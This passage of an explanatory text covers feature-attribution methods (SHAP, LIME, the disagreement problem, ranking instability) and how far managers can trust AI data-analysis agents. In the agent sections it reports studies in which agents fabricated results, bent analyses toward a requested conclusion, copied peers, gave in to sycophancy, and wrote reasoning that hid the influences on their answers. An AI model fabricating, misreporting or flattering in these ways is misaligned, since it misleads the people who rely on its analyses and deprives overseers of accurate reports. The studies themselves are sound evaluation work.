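The three models give the same answer for every past customer, so testing on held-out data cannot distinguish them. All three belong to the Rashomon set, the models that do about as well as the best one, yet they differ completely in how much each input counts. The difference has no practical effect until the overnight copying job fails. If b stays at 1 while a rises to 3, the models answer 6, 4 and 2.

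The manager can trace exactly how any one of these models reached its answer. But she can't conclude from the trace that the service desk's count is a better sign of trouble than the billing system's copy of it, because another training run might have put all the weight on the copy. Exact duplicates are rare in practice, but near-duplicates are common, such as the bills for the last two months.

### How SHAP and LIME work

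Exact Shapley values soon become expensive, because 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for computing or estimating them. The general version, KernelSHAP, treats the model as a sealed box that it can only run:

1. The analyst supplies a background sample, perhaps 100 past customers, to serve as the baseline.
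2. The program picks a set of inputs to keep at the customer's values and fills in the others from a background customer.
3. It runs the model on this mixed case, repeats the step with the other background customers and averages the answers. The average is an estimate of v(S).
4. It does the same for many other sets of inputs.
5. It fits a linear regression to the averages, with one coefficient for each input and with weights chosen so that the coefficients are the Shapley values.

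The coefficients are exact if the program covers every set of inputs, and estimates if it covers only some of them. They add up to the difference between the algorithm's answer for the customer and its average answer for the background sample.

Mixing one customer's values with another's can produce customers who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old who has been a customer for ten years. An alternative is to fill in the missing inputs only with values that plausibly go with those the program has kept. In the invented churn data, price rises and complaints are independent of each other, so both methods give 21.75 and 28. The results differ when inputs are related. Suppose the model is 2a and past customers have one complaint on average, so that a customer with three complaints is 4 points above the average answer. Free mixing gives all 4 points to a. The alternative gives 2 points each to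 a and b, because b is as good a clue to the answer as a, even though b is not in the model. A company therefore has to choose between free mixing, which describes the model's calculation, and the alternative, which describes how much each input helps to predict the answer.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues published in 2016, approximates the model near one customer with something simpler. The program makes many altered copies of the customer, runs the model on each, and gives the copies more weight the closer they are to the original. Then it looks for the simple model, usually a linear one with few inputs, that minimises

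Σ weight of copy × (model's answer − simple model's answer)² + a penalty for complexity.

The simple model's coefficients are the attributions. The customer with a price rise and a complaint has four possible copies, including the unaltered one. If each change halves a copy's weight and there is no penalty, the price rise gets about 32 points and the complaint about 37. If each change divides the weight by four, they get 37 and 42. The attributions depend on how much less weight is given to copies that differ more from the customer, and they need not add up to the 55 points that Shapley values divide.

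*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, treats KernelSHAP as a special case of this procedure, with weights set by Shapley's formula and no penalty. When SHAP and LIME give different explanations for the same customer, the difference may come only from the weights.

### When attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this situation in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, for which they interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists did not expect the numbers to match, and 24 thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable. They worried when methods named different inputs as the most important,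 ranked the inputs differently, or disagreed about whether an input had raised or lowered the answer.

The researchers turned these worries into measures. The simplest takes the k most important inputs according to each of two methods and computes

agreement = number of inputs on both lists / k.

A stricter measure counts an input only if it has the same position on both lists. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets: LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the answer changes as each input changes.

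In the COMPAS dataset of criminal-justice records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed better about which inputs were in the top five, but the data had only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three. For news articles, where the inputs are words, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the inputs were regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that ranked pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

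Half of the people who had met disagreement in their own work said they handled it with personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and another 36% had no answer. The paper's often-repeated finding that 86% had no principled solution combines these two groups and is based on 14 people.

Sarpong and Commey object that such comparisons often involve methods that compute different quantities. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods use the same baseline, define a missing input the same way, and use the same altered cases or path. Suppose a model answers 10x + y for a customer with x = 1 and y = 50. The gradient is 10 for x and 1 for y, so x ranks first. Another of the six methods multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives 10 for x and 50 for y, so y ranks first. Both rankings are right, because the gradient measures how much one more unit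 of an input would add to the answer, while the product measures how much the present amount contributes relative to zero.

The pattern in the 2022 results fits this objection. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed with a smoothed version of itself, and the gradient times the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the case. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. A good part of the disagreement problem therefore comes from giving different quantities the same name. This still affects the manager, because her software may call all of these numbers "importance", and a vendor who switches methods can change the top reported reason for a customer's risk without changing the model.

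*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that attribution methods agree about it, with the developer controlling how much they agree. This could leave a company with fewer confusing charts. But two methods that agree may both be misleading, and the company would be changing the model to suit the tools used to explain it.

### What an attribution does not tell the manager

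Managers are likely to read an attribution as a forecast of what would happen if an input changed. If the monthly fee has a large positive attribution, they will expect a lower fee to lower the risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail badly for methods that are "complete" and "linear", as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the answer and the average answer for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone.

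The theorem concerns one case, one input and a range of values around the input's present value. Take any two ways in which the answer might depend on the input within that range, such as rising or falling. The manager sees only the attributions and has to decide which of the two is true. Let the sensitivity of her decision rule be the chance that she recognises a falling answer, and its specificity the chance that she recognises a rising one, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then for every possible rule,

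sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin toss scores exactly 1, so no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem applies when the input varies continuously around its present value, some of the baseline lies outside the range in question, and the kind of model is flexible enough to behave in any way inside the range while following straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. The theorem does not cover the four-row churn table, because the table's inputs take only two values, but the researchers expect a similar result for inputs that can take more than a few values.

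An input can have an attribution of zero and still strongly affect a model's answers. Suppose the only input is the number of months since a customer's contract began. Completeness then requires its attribution to equal the customer's answer minus the average answer. If a customer in month 24 has a 10% risk of leaving, and the average is also 10%, the attribution is zero. But if the risk jumps to 40% in month 25, when customers become free to leave, this input is the one the manager most needs to watch. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that some of the rules on who could take part had no effect on the survival results.

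The theorem is about the worst case. It does not show that every attribution misleads, or that Shapley values divide the difference from the baseline wrongly. The researchers also note exceptions: most methods are reliable for linear models, and the plain gradient is enough for very small changes. Both 2026 papers discussed in this section describe the theorem loosely. One calls it a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is incorrect because SHAP has both.

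To see whether the worst case matters in practice, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They then tested how well each method could tell, in individual cases, whether raising an input would increase the answer more than lowering it, and whether the answer reacted strongly to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance on both tests. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

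They recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. To find out whether a lower fee would reduce the model's answer for a customer, the company can enter several lower fees and compare the results. Any such test shows how the model's answer changes, but the customer may react differently.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Many companies reduce attributions to a ranking, such as the top five reasons why customers leave. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of correlated inputs can have three desirable properties at once. It is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do. It is stable if it stays the same for all the models that training might produce. And it is complete if it decides every pair, without ties. (This has nothing to do with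 Bilodeau's use of the word "complete".)

The duplicated complaint counts illustrate the proof. The attribution is larger for a in model 2a and for b in model 2b. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say a. If the ranking is also stable, it must put a first for both models, so it is not faithful to model 2b. The same argument applies to any other pair of inputs that two models rank in opposite orders.

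It matters how often real data meet that condition. Caraker and colleagues, who are independent researchers, surveyed 77 public datasets. On each, they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a popular program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, changing only the random seed. They then looked at pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 and called a dataset unstable if the order of at least one pair differed from the majority order in at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%). By this standard, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among larger ones.

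The count is generous because a single unstable pair among hundreds is enough, even if nobody would put that pair in a top five. The collection also consists of research benchmarks, and companies may prepare their inputs differently. The preprint is inconsistent about how reliably 20 models detect the instability, giving a statistical power of 60% in some places and 32% in others. Still, in a well-known dataset on breast tumours, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons, so which one a study reported as more important would depend mostly on its random seed.

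In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, the inputs included five related kinds of income. For 43% of the rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection would have been different under another of the 25 models. A lender that has to explain its refusals would find that hard to defend.

The order in which two inputs are ranked becomes arbitrary only when they are both correlated and similarly important. In loan data from the company Lending Club, three pairs of inputs were correlated, but the order was stable in all three because one input in each pair clearly mattered more.

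Caraker and colleagues also wrote their theory in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The checking exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions. But a machine-checked proof establishes only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The central theorem assumes that models with opposite rankings exist, and the Lending Club data show that correlated inputs can fail to meet this condition. The more detailed results, such as how far one input's attribution exceeds another's, rest on assumptions that the researchers' own measurements support only roughly.

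### Averaging the attributions

The preprint recommends training multiple models, typically 25, and averaging their attributions. In the example with the duplicated count, the shares of a and b are 6 and 0 in one model, 3 and 3 in another, and 0 and 6 in a third, so both inputs average 3 and tie. Averages over real models will rarely be exactly equal, so the researchers use a statistical test and report inputs as tied if the gap between their averages is no larger than chance would explain.

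A ranking of the inputs has to allow ties to stay stable. A manager who wants to know whether the service desk's count or the billing system's count matters more will learn only that there is no settled answer. That is useful to know, but it won't help her choose which of the two reasons to give in a letter to a customer.

Averaging also multiplies the cost of training. To keep the risk of reversing a true order at 5%, the number of models must be at least

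2.71 × (σ / Δ)²,

where Δ is the true gap between two inputs' average attributions and σ is how much the gap varies from model to model. If the gap is half as large as its variation, 11 models are enough. For the two tumour measurements the gap is about 0.15 of its variation, which calls for about 120. The preprint's summary promises that 25 models bring reversals below 1%, but its tests on artificial data show 3% to 4%, down from 16% to 19% with single models, and the order of the tumour measurements still changed in about 30% of comparisons.

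The average can also mislead people when something goes wrong, because it describes what training tends to produce, while the company uses one model. If that model is 2a, the billing system's count has no effect on its answers, and a report that the two inputs are tied would lead an engineer to look for a fault in the wrong database. Caraker and colleagues accept this and suggest showing people who are debugging the model its own attributions, with a warning.

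The manager may find it simpler to combine related inputs before asking for shares. All three models give the two complaint counts a total of 6 points, so that combined figure is accurate for each model and does not change with retraining. Grouping works here because the two counts mean the same thing to the business. Grouping late payments with complaints merely because they were correlated would hide information.

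### Inputs that a network constructs itself

The inputs discussed so far have names that a manager understands, but many neural networks take in raw material, such as the text of emails or the minutes of every call, and compute their own intermediate quantities from it. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) contrasts these quantities with inputs that experts construct by hand. A psychiatrist working with brain scans may choose to measure the thickness of the cortex, and colleagues can discuss whether that is sensible. A network that learns from the same scans produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers that help it predict the target but may not correspond to anything psychiatrists have a word for.

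The meaning may also be spread out, with each internal number reflecting several things and each thing affecting several numbers. A network could compute the scorecard's answer from two internal numbers, h₁ = p + c and h₂ = p − c, because

5 + 7.5h₁ − 2.5h₂ = 5 + 5p + 10c.

For a customer with a price rise and a complaint, h₁ is 2 and contributes 15 points, while h₂ is 0 and contributes nothing. These contributions are exact, but neither number represents the price rise or the complaint by itself. With two internal numbers, the manager can work backwards to the 5 and 10 points she knows. With several hundred, and with interactions among them, she could learn that the 117th number added 12 points to a customer's risk and still not know how much each input counted.

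An analyst can ignore the internal numbers and instead estimate how much each piece of the raw material, such as each word in a complaint, contributed to the answer. But there are then hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the methods that Krishna and colleagues tested gave more conflicting results for words than for the few columns of a table. A single word's share is also hard to interpret, since "not" may matter only because of the word after it.

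Ratti, a philosopher of science, argues that the loss matters more for some purposes than for others. In cancer research, a model that nobody can translate into biological mechanisms is a poor explanation of how tumours grow. But it can still sort tumours into types, which researchers can compare with clinical and laboratory measurements. Similarly, if the telephone company only wants a list of customers to call, it can judge a network that reads emails by whether the people on the list tend to leave. If it wants to know which part of its service makes customers leave, it needs inputs that correspond to things it could change.

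## What changes when an AI agent analyses the data?

A churn model predicts only the outcome its builders chose before training, whereas an AI agent accepts any question a manager types and writes a new calculation each time. The calculation is often short and ordinary, such as adding up last quarter's invoices, so people can usually read it more easily than the weights of a neural network. But the manager may struggle to foresee which calculation the agent will choose, and to check afterwards whether the written answer describes it correctly.

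### From a plain question to a written answer

An AI analyst consists of a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, and an ordinary program called a harness. The model writes a step, such as a database query. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

Suppose a sales manager at a software company asks, "Which deals are at risk?" Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, collected this question from one of six companies that were building such agents. The company had its own definition. A deal was at risk if it had less than a 50% chance of success and was due to close within 30 days, or if the customer had billing problems or was using the product less. An agent without this definition has to make one up, and more choices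 follow:

1. **Interpretation.** The agent turns "at risk" into a condition that the data can meet. It might look for a low chance of success, a long silence from the customer, or signs that the customer is unhappy.
2. **Tables.** The deals are in the sales system, the invoices in a billing database and the usage figures in a third place. If the agent leaves out the billing database, it misses every deal whose only warning sign is an unpaid bill.
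3. **Query.** The systems have no common customer number, so the agent has to match company names. A strict match treats "IBM" and "International Business Machines" as different customers, while a loose one may merge two firms that have nothing to do with each other.
4. **Calculation.** "Using the product less" needs a period and a size. The agent can compare this month with last month or with the same month last year, and it can count any drop or only drops of more than 10%.
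5. **Written answer.** The agent reports a list of deals, and may or may not mention the choices behind it.

Each of these steps contains at least one fork, a point in an analysis where two or more choices are defensible. Three readings of "at risk", two sets of tables, two ways to match names and four definitions of falling usage already give 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 48 possible analyses. Some will produce the same list, but the manager sees the result of only one and doesn't know how much the others differ.

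The situation resembles predictive multiplicity, but there a company can at least test competing churn models on held-out data. It can't use past outcomes to decide whether "at risk" should include customers who pay late, because that depends on what the manager wants to do with the list.

Human analysts face the same choices. Someone who has worked at the company for years probably knows the definition, and a newcomer can ask. An AI analyst could ask too, but in the experiments below each agent had to finish the job alone.

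### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three hypotheses

Competent people often get different results from the same data. In a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI analysts. They used the football data, data from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys going back to 1948. The four language models, all from 2025, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

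The researchers were more specific than the sales manager, telling every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, such as the difference in the chance of a red card after adjusting for other factors. The agents still had to choose how to clean the data, which other factors to include and how to calculate the uncertainty. Each agent then stated whether its analysis supported the hypothesis.

Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents one of five personas, or versions of the instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false and one as true. The fourth asked for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis. The fifth told the agent that it must maximise the evidence for the hypothesis and that the user did not care how.

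A separate agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then audited every run by reading the full record of its code and results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The rest failed for reasons such as inventing results, estimating the wrong quantity or giving no measure of uncertainty.

The agents disagreed even in the runs that passed, where their estimates for the election data ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 points in the programming trial.

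Most of this difference came from asking the agent to find support. Merely describing the hypothesis as true instead of false had a modest effect. A manager who writes "I think revenue is growing, can you check?" therefore probably does little harm, but one who writes "find me evidence that revenue is growing" may well get it regardless of the data.

The audit removed many of the worst analyses, rejecting 21% to 23% of runs with the three milder personas, and 53% and 57% with the two that sought confirmation. Removing those runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. Good behaviour under neutral instructions was a poor guide to behaviour under pressure. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of rejected runs rose from 5% with the neutral persona to 48% with the most insistent one. The auditor ran on the same language model as some of the agents, so it may have overlooked mistakes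 it shared with them.

Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw a reason. Their estimates clustered around the team's own. The details the team had not written down made little difference in this case, although one example can't show that a written method will always be enough.

### Is trading volume rising or falling?

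Business questions rarely specify exactly what to measure, and that choice can matter more than all the later steps of the analysis. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) left the choice to 150 AI agents. In March 2026 they gave the agents the same trading records, about seven billion rows, for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. One hundred agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers kept the agents apart, because in trial runs some had found and copied other agents' results.

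One of the six questions was how much trading volume had changed per year between 2015 and 2024. Volume can mean the number of shares traded or their value in dollars. Agents that counted dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Every estimate was statistically significant, so the usual check for chance results did not flag any of them.

Both answers are right. The dollar value is the number of shares times their price, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. The fund's price rose by about 11% a year over the decade, and −4.6 + 11 is about 6. Likewise, a retailer that sold 1,000 coats at €100 last year and 950 at €112 this year would see its sales fall by 5% in coats and rise by 6.4% in euros.

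The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variance in the agents' answers. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the share that a choice explains is

1 − (variance within groups that made the same choice / variance among all agents).

If all the agents that counted dollars had given one number and all those that counted shares had given another, that choice would have accounted for 100% of the variation in their answers. The agents came close to this. The middle half of all answers spanned 10.7 percentage points, but the middle half within each group spanned at most 0.25 points.

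Running the analysis many times and taking the mean would not help. Sixty agents counted shares. If the other 90 all counted dollars, the mean would be about

0.6 × 6.1 + 0.4 × (−4.6) = 1.8% a year,

which is the growth rate of neither quantity. Averaging is useful when the answers are noisy estimates of one number, but here they measure two different things.

Other questions caused less trouble:

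| Question about the fund | Typical answer (% a year) | Range of the middle half (points) | Most influential choice | Variance it explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between quoted buying and selling prices | −6.2 | 0.4 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Volatility within the day | 3.1 | 0.5 | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
| How far a trade moves the price | −10.3 | 10.3 | Which measure to use | 62% |
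| Trading volume | 5.8 | 10.7 | Dollars or shares | 95% |

The quoted gap has one generally accepted meaning, so the agents' answers were nearly the same. One choice explained most of the variance in those answers, but the variance was so small that the choice hardly matters in practice. A manager can probably foresee an AI analyst's answer quite well when her question allows only one reading and she already knows roughly what the data look like. The answer is more likely to surprise her when she uses a term with several possible meanings, such as "volume", "growth" or "active customer".

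How an agent interpreted a question depended partly on its language model. 87% of the Sonnet agents measured market efficiency with one family of measures, while all the Opus agents used another. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. All but one counted shares, whereas most of the Claude agents had counted dollars. A company that switched AI suppliers could therefore see a rising trend become a falling one even though its data hadn't changed.

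The near-unanimity of the OpenAI agents also shows why agreement is not proof. They agreed because they had made the same choice, and a manager who saw only their answers would not have learned that there was another option. Similarly, all 150 Claude agents estimated the yearly change with the same kind of regression, while 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had used relative changes. Gao and Xiao note that they asked for an average change per year, which may have steered the agents towards regression.

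### Why review did not settle the disagreement

Gao and Xiao next tested whether AI reviewers could bring the agents' answers closer together. Two reviewers, one running on each Claude model, rated every report and described its main weaknesses, and each agent then revised its work. In response, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the range of the middle half of the answers changed by less than 11% on all six questions. On the volume question, 41% of the agents moved towards the median answer and 40% moved away from it.

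This is probably because a reviewer can point out a mistake, but neither counting dollars nor counting shares is a mistake. A reviewer can fairly object that a dollar figure mixes trading with rising prices, or that a share count ignores how much more a share was worth in 2024 than in 2015. If these objections are equally good, some agents will switch in each direction and the spread will stay about the same.

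In the last stage, the agents revised their work again after receiving the five highest-rated reports, and their answers became more alike. Among agents that converged on the same family of measures, the spread of answers fell by 80% to 99%. On market efficiency, for example, 71% of the agents that had used one family switched to the measure in the top-rated reports.

The switches on volume suggest that the agents were imitating the reports rather than responding to a better argument in them. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and of those that had used shares, 68% switched to dollars. An argument good enough to move the first group to shares should have kept the second group from leaving them. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the switches and attribute them to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user seems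 to want.

The agents also still disagreed after the exchange. If 90 agents counted dollars and 60 counted shares beforehand, roughly 50 would count dollars and 100 would count shares afterwards. The spread of answers collapsed only among agents using the same family of measures, although the paper's summary describes it simply as collapsing. Across all agents, the spread grew on some questions and shrank on others.

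The researchers tried only one round of review, with simple instructions. In the last stage, they told the agents to read the top reports and then submit another version, which an agent could easily take as a request to follow the examples. A better-designed procedure might work better. Even so, if a manager shows several agents one another's answers and they then agree, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

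### The same request, ten times

Unlike a frozen churn model, a language model may answer the same request differently each time, even if nobody changes its instructions, the data or the settings.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured this with 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The task had five steps: combine twelve yearly files, mark the people the government had reappointed, calculate a reappointment rate for each department and year, test whether the rate was related to the number of appointments, and draw a chart. They used six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3. Each model received the task both all at once and one step at a time, at four temperature settings, with ten attempts per combination, for a total of 480 attempts.

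Temperature controls how often a language model picks a less probable next word. At zero, it should always pick the most probable one, but its scripts could still differ between runs. Tiny rounding differences in a provider's computers can change which word comes out as most probable, and one different word early in a script can change what follows.

The biggest differences in the results came from how the scripts prepared the data. To mark reappointments, for instance, a script has to sort the records and decide which is a person's first appointment, and the way it breaks ties can change which record it picks. About 1.5% of the records had no department. One script might keep them as a separate group while another drops them, and a programmer could read either script without noticing anything wrong.

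These small choices affected the final regression, where the estimated slope varied in size and even in sign. Most attempts still showed no statistically significant relationship. Only a few, all from scripts written in one go, would have led someone to report one. This broad agreement is some comfort to a manager who only needs to know whether there is a clear trend.

The study covers one task, and the models wrote their scripts without seeing any results. An AI agent can look at a table, notice that a department has no name and act on that. This could make its answers more consistent, but it also gives the agent more chances to choose differently. Cui and Alexander recommend running any such analysis several times, with models from at least two providers, and looking at all the results.

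### Wrong answers that look normal

The conflicting answers about trading volume were all defensible. Agents also make ordinary mistakes, and a benchmark with known answers can show how often.

In March 2026, EPIC Data Lab, a research group at Berkeley, and Hasura PromptQL, a software business, offered a 54-question test called the Data Agent Benchmark on their website. Ma and colleagues have since described a larger version with 104 questions about 17 datasets. A typical question is which American states closed customer cases fastest over the past six quarters.

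Every question requires data from at least two databases. The researchers also made the data messy on purpose, to imitate what companies had described to them. They gave the same book different identifiers in different tables, hid publication dates in descriptions, and wrote one contract's value as "1.5M" and another's as "one million five hundred thousand dollars".

Three agents attempted each question of the larger version five times. With each dataset weighted equally, GPT-5.5 was correct in 57% of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. These models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 may do better.

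With five attempts per question, the best agent found the right answer at least once on 70% of the questions. This score counts a question as 100% even if only two of the five attempts were right, while the average across attempts counts it as 40%. The 70% is of little use to a manager, who would have five answers and no way of telling which to believe.

A company with tidy data could expect better results than these. But the benchmark is lenient in two ways. It counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, even next to a wrong one. It also leaves out open questions that managers often ask, such as "why are my sales going down?", because these have no single correct answer.

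Ma and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-5, to sort 196 of the agents' unsuccessful attempts by type of failure. In 57% of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the agent had a suitable plan and the right data but carried out the plan incorrectly. In another 31%, the agent followed a plan that could not have produced the right answer, and in 11% it used the wrong data.

A faulty plan can look sensible. To find which decade's books have the highest average rating, for example, an agent might average the ratings of each book first and then average the results. Suppose a decade has two books, one with a single five-star review and the other with 99 reviews that average three stars. The average of the two books' ratings is 4.0, but the average of all 100 reviews is 3.02. Both calculations run without an error, and the agent could truthfully report either result as "the average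 rating".

Mistakes in carrying out an analysis are just as easy to miss. In one attempt, an agent searched medical records for the word "MALE" and also found it inside "FEMALE", so it recorded the wrong sex for some patients. In another, code meant to find a book's year of publication picked up part of its ISBN instead.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A researcher who checked 30 attempts by hand agreed completely with GPT-5 on 20. A newer model, GPT-5.4, attributed 44% of the wrong answers to execution and 42% to planning. In all three assessments, these two types of error were much more common than choosing the wrong data, so a manager would need to check more than whether the agent had used the right tables.

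*Evals for Data Agents*, a note on a talk by Shreya Shankar, one of the benchmark's creators, adds that agents often wrote a plan at the start and kept to it even after the data contradicted it.

A short record with no errors can also be a sign that the agent missed a problem in the data. In one dataset on government contracts, the researchers had corrupted the contract numbers. When they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a hint about this, it used its tools about 49 times per attempt. Without the hint, it used them about 23 times, never discovered the corruption and returned wrong answers. But on a question about sales staff, a hint did harm: an agent replaced a right answer with a wrong one because it had read a warning about corrupted identifiers that did not apply to that question. Removing the hints changed each agent's overall accuracy by no more than four points.

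### Does the explanation describe what the agent did?

An AI analyst leaves two kinds of evidence. The harness saves the queries, the code and their results, and the language model writes an explanation, which may include reasoning along the way as well as the final report. Managers usually read the explanation, which is the weaker evidence.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed a known influence on their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

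Both models date from early 2025, and they were answering multiple-choice questions rather than analysing data. But the same thing could happen when a manager mentions that she expects growth and the agent then chooses to measure dollar volume. The agent might explain in its report that dollar volume is the standard measure, which is a good reason but may have had nothing to do with the choice. The manager could learn more by asking a fresh agent the same question without mentioning her expectation.

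Sometimes an agent's explanation does not match its own work. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, which used models from 2025, some agents confidently reported results they had made up entirely. Others repeated the football study's published findings from their training data instead of analysing the dataset. In fewer than 1% of analyses in the main experiment, the agent got the direction of the result wrong, for instance by declaring the hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed the other way. The AI auditor missed some of these errors, so the researchers corrected them with a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the stated conclusion.

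*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. It reports fabrication rates of 31% to 36% for Claude Code and 5% to 8% for OpenAI's Codex. Some of Claude Code's fabrications came after an experiment had failed. Reviewers who could also see the agents' files gave every agent a lower score than a separate review had. These rates should not be applied to routine business questions, because writing a research paper is much harder than totalling invoices and gives an agent more occasion to invent a result. They do show that fabrication had not disappeared by May 2026.

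An agent can also misdescribe a calculation it did run. Later in their work, Gao and Xiao used agents running on newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, to recheck ten published studies. One agent wrote an invalid procedure and labelled it a "randomization test", the name of a respected statistical method. The numbers would have looked plausible, and someone who read only the label would have had no reason to doubt them. A second agent found the problem by reading the code.

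More often, the explanation is incomplete. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) use the term "silent decision" for a choice that an agent makes in its code but does not mention in its report. They built a tool that goes through the code line by line, links each choice to any sentence that describes it, and marks the choices that have none. Dropping the records without a department would be a typical silent decision if the report did not mention it.

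Not every silent decision is a fault, since a report that listed them all would be unreadable. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. Balaji and colleagues note that about a third of 1,120 choices recovered in the study by Bertran and colleagues did not fit the categories that the researchers had prepared, and that at least one such choice changed a conclusion. (They also quote a pass rate of 86% for that study's audit, while the version of March 2026 gives 67%.)

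### What the saved query can and cannot establish

If the saved query adds up a column of dollar amounts, the answer is in dollars, whatever its label in the report. Somebody who can read the query can also check that the number in the report matches the one the database returned. A simple total is easier to trace than the churn model's answers were, because each row contributes exactly its own amount. The manager can therefore trace an AI analyst's answer even if she could not have foreseen it.

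But the query doesn't show why the agent chose dollars, or whether the manager would have wanted shares. Once she knows there was a choice, she can decide which she wants, and a company can define such words in advance. Reading the record still takes time and some skill. On the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used its tools about 30 times for an average question and 159 times for its hardest one, and few managers would read through a record that long.

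Some steps also leave no query that explains the result. One company that Ma and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether its support staff took longer to solve problems in customers' live systems than other problems. It planned to have a language model read every support ticket and sort it into one of the two groups. The record would then contain each ticket's label but not how the model arrived at it, so the manager would again be relying on a neural network that she cannot follow.

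The agents in the benchmark instead nearly always wrote search patterns to pull facts out of text. A programmer can read these patterns, but they failed on dates such as "March the 18th, 2019", and no agent correctly answered any question about the patents dataset. Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents better tools for extracting facts, including ones based on language models. Such tools would probably produce more correct answers but leave the manager fewer steps to inspect.

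## Does seeing how a model works help people judge its answers?

A company may prefer a tool whose steps its staff can inspect, even if it is a little less accurate. This preference makes sense only if seeing the steps helps staff judge the answers. Experiments with predictive models support that idea less than one would expect, and their results depend a good deal on what the researchers counted as help.

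### Foreseeing, accepting, noticing and deciding

Suppose a manager has to order coats for a shop. She guesses that the model will recommend 100, but it recommends 120. She orders 110, and customers turn out to want 90. If m is the model's answer, g her guess of it, u her own final figure and a the actual demand, then

foresight error = |m − g| = 20

deviation from the model = |m − u| = 10

decision error = |a − u| = 20.

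The foresight error measures how well she can foresee the model's answer, and the deviation measures how far she departs from it. A small deviation is good when the model is right and bad when it is wrong, so noticing mistakes means departing from the model when it is far off. Here the model was 30 coats too high, and because she doubted it, her decision was only 20 too high. That remaining gap is the decision error, which is the error that costs the shop money.

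An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. If it had led the manager to foresee the model's answer of 120 exactly and to order that many, her foresight error and her deviation would both have been zero, but her decision error would have risen to 30.

### Pricing apartments with and without the formula

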